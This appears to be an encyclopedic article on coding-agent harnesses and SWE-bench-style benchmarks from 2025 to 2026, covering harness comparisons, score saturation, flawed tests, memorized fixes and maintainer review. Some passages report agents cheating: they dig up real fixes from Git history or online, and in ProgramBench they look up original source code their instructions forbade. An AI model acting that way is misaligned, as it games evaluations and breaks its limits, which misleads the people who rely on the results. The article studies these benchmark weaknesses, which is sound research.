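By July 2026, OpenHands could run Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini CLI in place of its own agent, according to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026). It connects to them through a shared protocol called ACP, so users can switch agents while staying on the OpenHands platform.

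Barbaste and colleagues examined the source code of eleven harnesses, including OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent. None used a general-purpose agent framework, such as LangChain, in the code that runs the agent. Agentless had searched code with embeddings, but none of the eleven did. They used simpler methods, such as text search and matching file names.

Barbaste and colleagues also divided each harness into seven parts, including the loop, tools, context handling and safety controls. They used mini-SWE-agent as the example of the simplest design for six of them. Claude Code, by comparison, had 43 tools. They did not run the agents on a benchmark, but noted that mini-SWE-agent's reported scores were in the same range as those of far larger systems. They concluded that the extra code in larger systems is mainly for purposes other than completing tasks, such as safety and error recovery. mini-SWE-agent's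 built-in safety controls are limits on cost and steps. Codex also has rules about which actions to allow, a model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox that restricts what its commands can reach. Those protections matter much more on a programmer's own computer than in a disposable test container.

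## Measuring models with one common agent, 2025–2026

A SWE-bench score depends on both the model and the harness. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo resolved 11.0% of SWE-bench Lite with a plain shell and 18.0% with SWE-agent's commands. AI companies also use different methods to report their own results, so their scores can differ for reasons unrelated to their models. Running every model in the same harness removes much of this problem, and mini-SWE-agent has become a common choice because it adds little of its own.

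### The Bash Only leaderboard

The SWE-bench developers use mini-SWE-agent for a leaderboard called Bash Only, which covers the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Every model gets the same instructions and the same single tool. The developers occasionally make general fixes and clarify the instructions, but they do not tune the setup to raise scores. A model's rank therefore depends mainly on the model, although the setup favors models that are good at using shell commands.

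Scores also depend on the harness's version. The switch to tool calling in mini-SWE-agent 2.x could raise the score of a model that often formatted its commands wrongly, without making it better at fixing bugs. A model with little training in tool calling could score lower. The change in temperature could also affect scores.

Changing the test setup can have a large effect on models' scores. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its own harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Its default graph now leaves out the earlier results.

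### From 54% to 97% on Verified

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, ran 84 models on Verified with mini-SWE-agent. The table below shows five of them, with the tasks grouped by how long a programmer would need.

| Model | All 500 tasks | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 73% | 48% | 14% | $0.35 |
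| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 84% | 65% | 26% | $0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 88% | 75% | 40% | $1.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 93% | 88% | 74% | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 98% | 97% | 90% | $1.29 |

Claude Opus 5 resolved 213 more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro. About 128 of them, or 60%, came from the middle group, which is the largest. The one-to-four-hour tasks had the biggest rise in percentage terms. Most of that rise came after Claude Opus 4.5, which failed more than half of those tasks. These runs may span different versions of mini-SWE-agent, but that could hardly explain the overall rise of 42.6 points.

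Of the 500 tasks, 455 would take a programmer less than an hour, and only three would take more than four hours. A score of 97% is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle jobs that take days.

High scores also became cheaper. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 resolved 96.4% of the tasks at $0.10 each, and GPT-5.6 Luna resolved 93.0% at $0.04 each. In 2024, SWE-agent cost an average of $1.59 per resolved task on the full set.

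SWE-agent's 12.47% is not directly comparable with these scores because it comes from the full set, on which GPT-4o scored only about half as high as on Verified. The difference between 12.47% and 97.0% therefore reflects easier and fairer tasks and a different harness, as well as better models.

By September 2026, the seven best models in Vals AI's runs scored between 95.0% and 97.0%. The first-place model solved ten more tasks than the seventh, a difference of about 1.6 standard errors, so the benchmark could no longer rank them reliably. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs new models on it.

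### Whether the harness still matters

Vals AI also ran two of the models in commercial harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 88.6% of Verified with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The gap of 14 tasks is about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. Claude Code cost $0.67 a task, compared with $1.92 for mini-SWE-agent, and took about a quarter of the time. The model may therefore have reasoned less in the Claude Code runs, in which case the comparison does not isolate the effect of the harness.

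GPT-5.5 had a larger gap, scoring 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex. But *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety, found that Codex did better than Terminus-2, another harness that offers only a command line. SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark from Scale AI, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages.

| Model | Tasks | Command-line harness | Company's harness |
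|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Verified | 88.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 85.8% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.5 | Verified | 82.6% (mini-SWE-agent) | 76.4% (Codex) |
| GPT-5.4 | Pro | 50.5% (Terminus-2) | 54.7% (Codex) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Pro | 38.3% (Terminus-2) | 50.7% (Codex) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Pro | 37.4% (Terminus-2) | 52.1% (Codex) |

The two smaller GPT-5.4 models gained 12 to 15 points from Codex, while the full model's smaller gain could be chance. This fits the view in Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* that the harness matters most for weaker models. On Verified, Epoch found that changing the harness shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

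*Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons. It tested seven harnesses, mostly general-purpose assistants such as OpenClaw. Each harness ran three times with each of three models on 350 GitHub issues in eight groups of programming languages. All had the same task instructions and one-hour limit.

With the model fixed, the gap between the best and worst harness was 10.2 points for both GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 24.3 points for Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest of the three. GenericAgent, a harness that uses few tokens, came last with every model. If GenericAgent and a variant derived from it are excluded, the gaps shrink to 4.4, 5.6 and 10.3 points. GenericAgent was also by far the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it resolved 71.5% of the tasks for $12 in total, while the best harness, Hermes Agent, resolved 81.7% for $36.

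Zheng and colleagues also showed that the way a harness collects a patch can greatly affect the results. When GLM 5.1 had to write its patch as text in OpenClaw, it resolved 19.3% of the tasks, because 69.1% of the patches could not be applied. It resolved 71.2% when it edited the files directly and the benchmark's software built the patch from them. The single-attempt systems of 2023 and early 2024 had the same problem with patches written as text.

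Harness design can still change a score by several points, and by far more when a basic function works badly. But these comparisons do not show that a harness with more tools is generally better than a plain shell. SWE-bench Verified can no longer test this well for the best models, because a better harness could add at most three points to a score of 97%.

### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

OpenAI, which had organized the screening behind Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the remaining tasks have faulty tests, and models have seen some of the answers in training.

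At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws that made them "extremely difficult or impossible" to solve. Some tests require details that the issue never mentions. One Pylint task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Other tests check for fixes that the issue doesn't describe. A SymPy task describes one fault in a function, but its tests cover three, because the original pull request fixed all three.

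OpenAI checked for memorized answers by having GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for a Django task from a short piece of the issue. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and recited details of the issue and the fix, including line numbers. These selected examples prove that the models had seen some answers, but they don't show how many points this added to the models' scores.

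OpenAI's figure implies about 82 flawed tasks. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, but sixteen models have since scored higher in Vals AI's runs. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks in all, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones.

Memory is one explanation. While working on a Django task whose tests require a setting that the task description doesn't mention, `edit_only`, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. Newer models may also be better at predicting what a project's developers would have done, and some of the flaws may have been less serious than the reviewers thought. The scores alone cannot separate these explanations.

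An agent with a shell may also be able to look up the answer. CAIS found agents searching for the real fix in a repository's Git history, which records past and later changes, and looking for corrected code online. Zheng and colleagues found later fixes still present in the test environments for 300 tasks in languages other than Python. After they removed this history, Claude Opus 4.7's score in OpenClaw fell by 8.0 points.

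OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. In one task, the instructions specify one leading space but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions will fail.

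### Short requests and human reviewers

SWE-bench issues also contain more information than programmers usually give an agent. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 opening requests from real sessions with coding agents. In 88% of them, the user described only the problem or the desired feature, sometimes with minor details such as a link. Only 7% of the issues in Verified and Pro were that sparse.

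Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 tasks from the two benchmarks to match the real requests, then ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent. Every model scored lower, by 6.4 points on average. For bug fixes, a statement of how the software should behave mattered most. In a follow-up experiment with four models, removing it lowered scores by about 8 points. Neither removing the steps to reproduce the bug nor using casual wording made a measurable difference.

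Part of this drop may come from the grading. The hidden tests stayed the same, so a model with less information could choose a reasonable behavior that the tests reject. The agents also could not ask questions, which they could do in a real session. The seven models did not include the strongest ones, such as Claude Opus 5, which might infer the missing information better.

Human reviewers apply standards that tests do not cover. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. They accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged, so METR measured the agents against that rate. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. Their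 reasons included poor code quality, breaking other code, and failing to fix the problem.

The agents had no chance to revise their patches after a review, as a human programmer normally would. They also used models from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate may have changed since.

Faults can still turn up after a project merges an agent's work. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five commercial agents, including Codex and Claude Code. They searched for later pull requests that edited the same files within 30 days, and used human reviewers and a language model to judge which corrected the original change.

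The comparison with humans covers a smaller group from the first half of 2025. Of 2,012 agent pull requests, 3.68% needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Worse code is not necessarily the reason, since the agents may have received different kinds of work or lighter reviews. The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work.

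### Harder tests run with mini-SWE-agent

Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid the weaknesses of Verified while keeping mini-SWE-agent as the common harness. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks in 91 open-source repositories and five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. A hand-written program grades each answer by checking how the software behaves, so the agent can choose its own function names and design. The agents have no internet access.

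*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes one task in which the agent must extend ABS, a small programming language. ABS users can already select part of a list by giving a start and an end, and the agent must add a step size so that a program can take every second item, for example. DeepSWE solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-bench Pro.

In early results, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of DeepSWE, Claude Opus 4.8 58% and Gemini 3 Flash 5%. Vals AI's scores for the same models on Verified were closer together and put Claude Opus 4.8 ahead, at 88.6%, with GPT-5.5 at 82.6% and Gemini 3 Flash at 75.0%. The DeepSWE tasks are harder and newer, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from difficulty and how much from models not having memorized the answers.

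Scores have since risen. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE v1.1*, a list of published results, shows Kimi K3.1 Pro at 75.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 in sixth place at 74.3%. The companies ran these tests themselves. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, used Claude Code as the harness, and Anthropic used its own standard setup, so neither score is directly comparable with the mini-SWE-agent results.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to rebuild an entire program without its source code. The benchmark uses 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg. The agent can run the finished program and read its documentation, and must write a new version that behaves the same way. It can use any programming language and has up to 1,000 steps and six hours.

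To create the tests, Yang and colleagues had mini-SWE-agent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 try many inputs on the original program and record the results. They discarded tests that the original did not pass reliably and tests that a dummy program could pass. The median task has 770 tests, and the new program must pass them all.

None of the nine models tested by May 2026 fully rebuilt any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3.0% of the tasks. The nine did not include Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, so current models may do better. The harness may also have lowered some models' scores. GPT-5.4 averaged only 16 calls per task and might have scored higher if the harness had prompted it to keep checking its work.

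The agents had no internet access in the main experiment. In a separate experiment with access, a panel of language models flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks for three of the four models tested. The agents had mostly looked up the original source code, which their instructions forbade.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* tests whether an agent can build features, investigate difficult bugs and follow a project's coding conventions. Half of its 100 tasks are private. With mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a "basic" solve rate of 61.8% and a stricter "tasteful" solve rate of 39.3%. GPT-6 Astra is close behind, at 60% and 36.8%.
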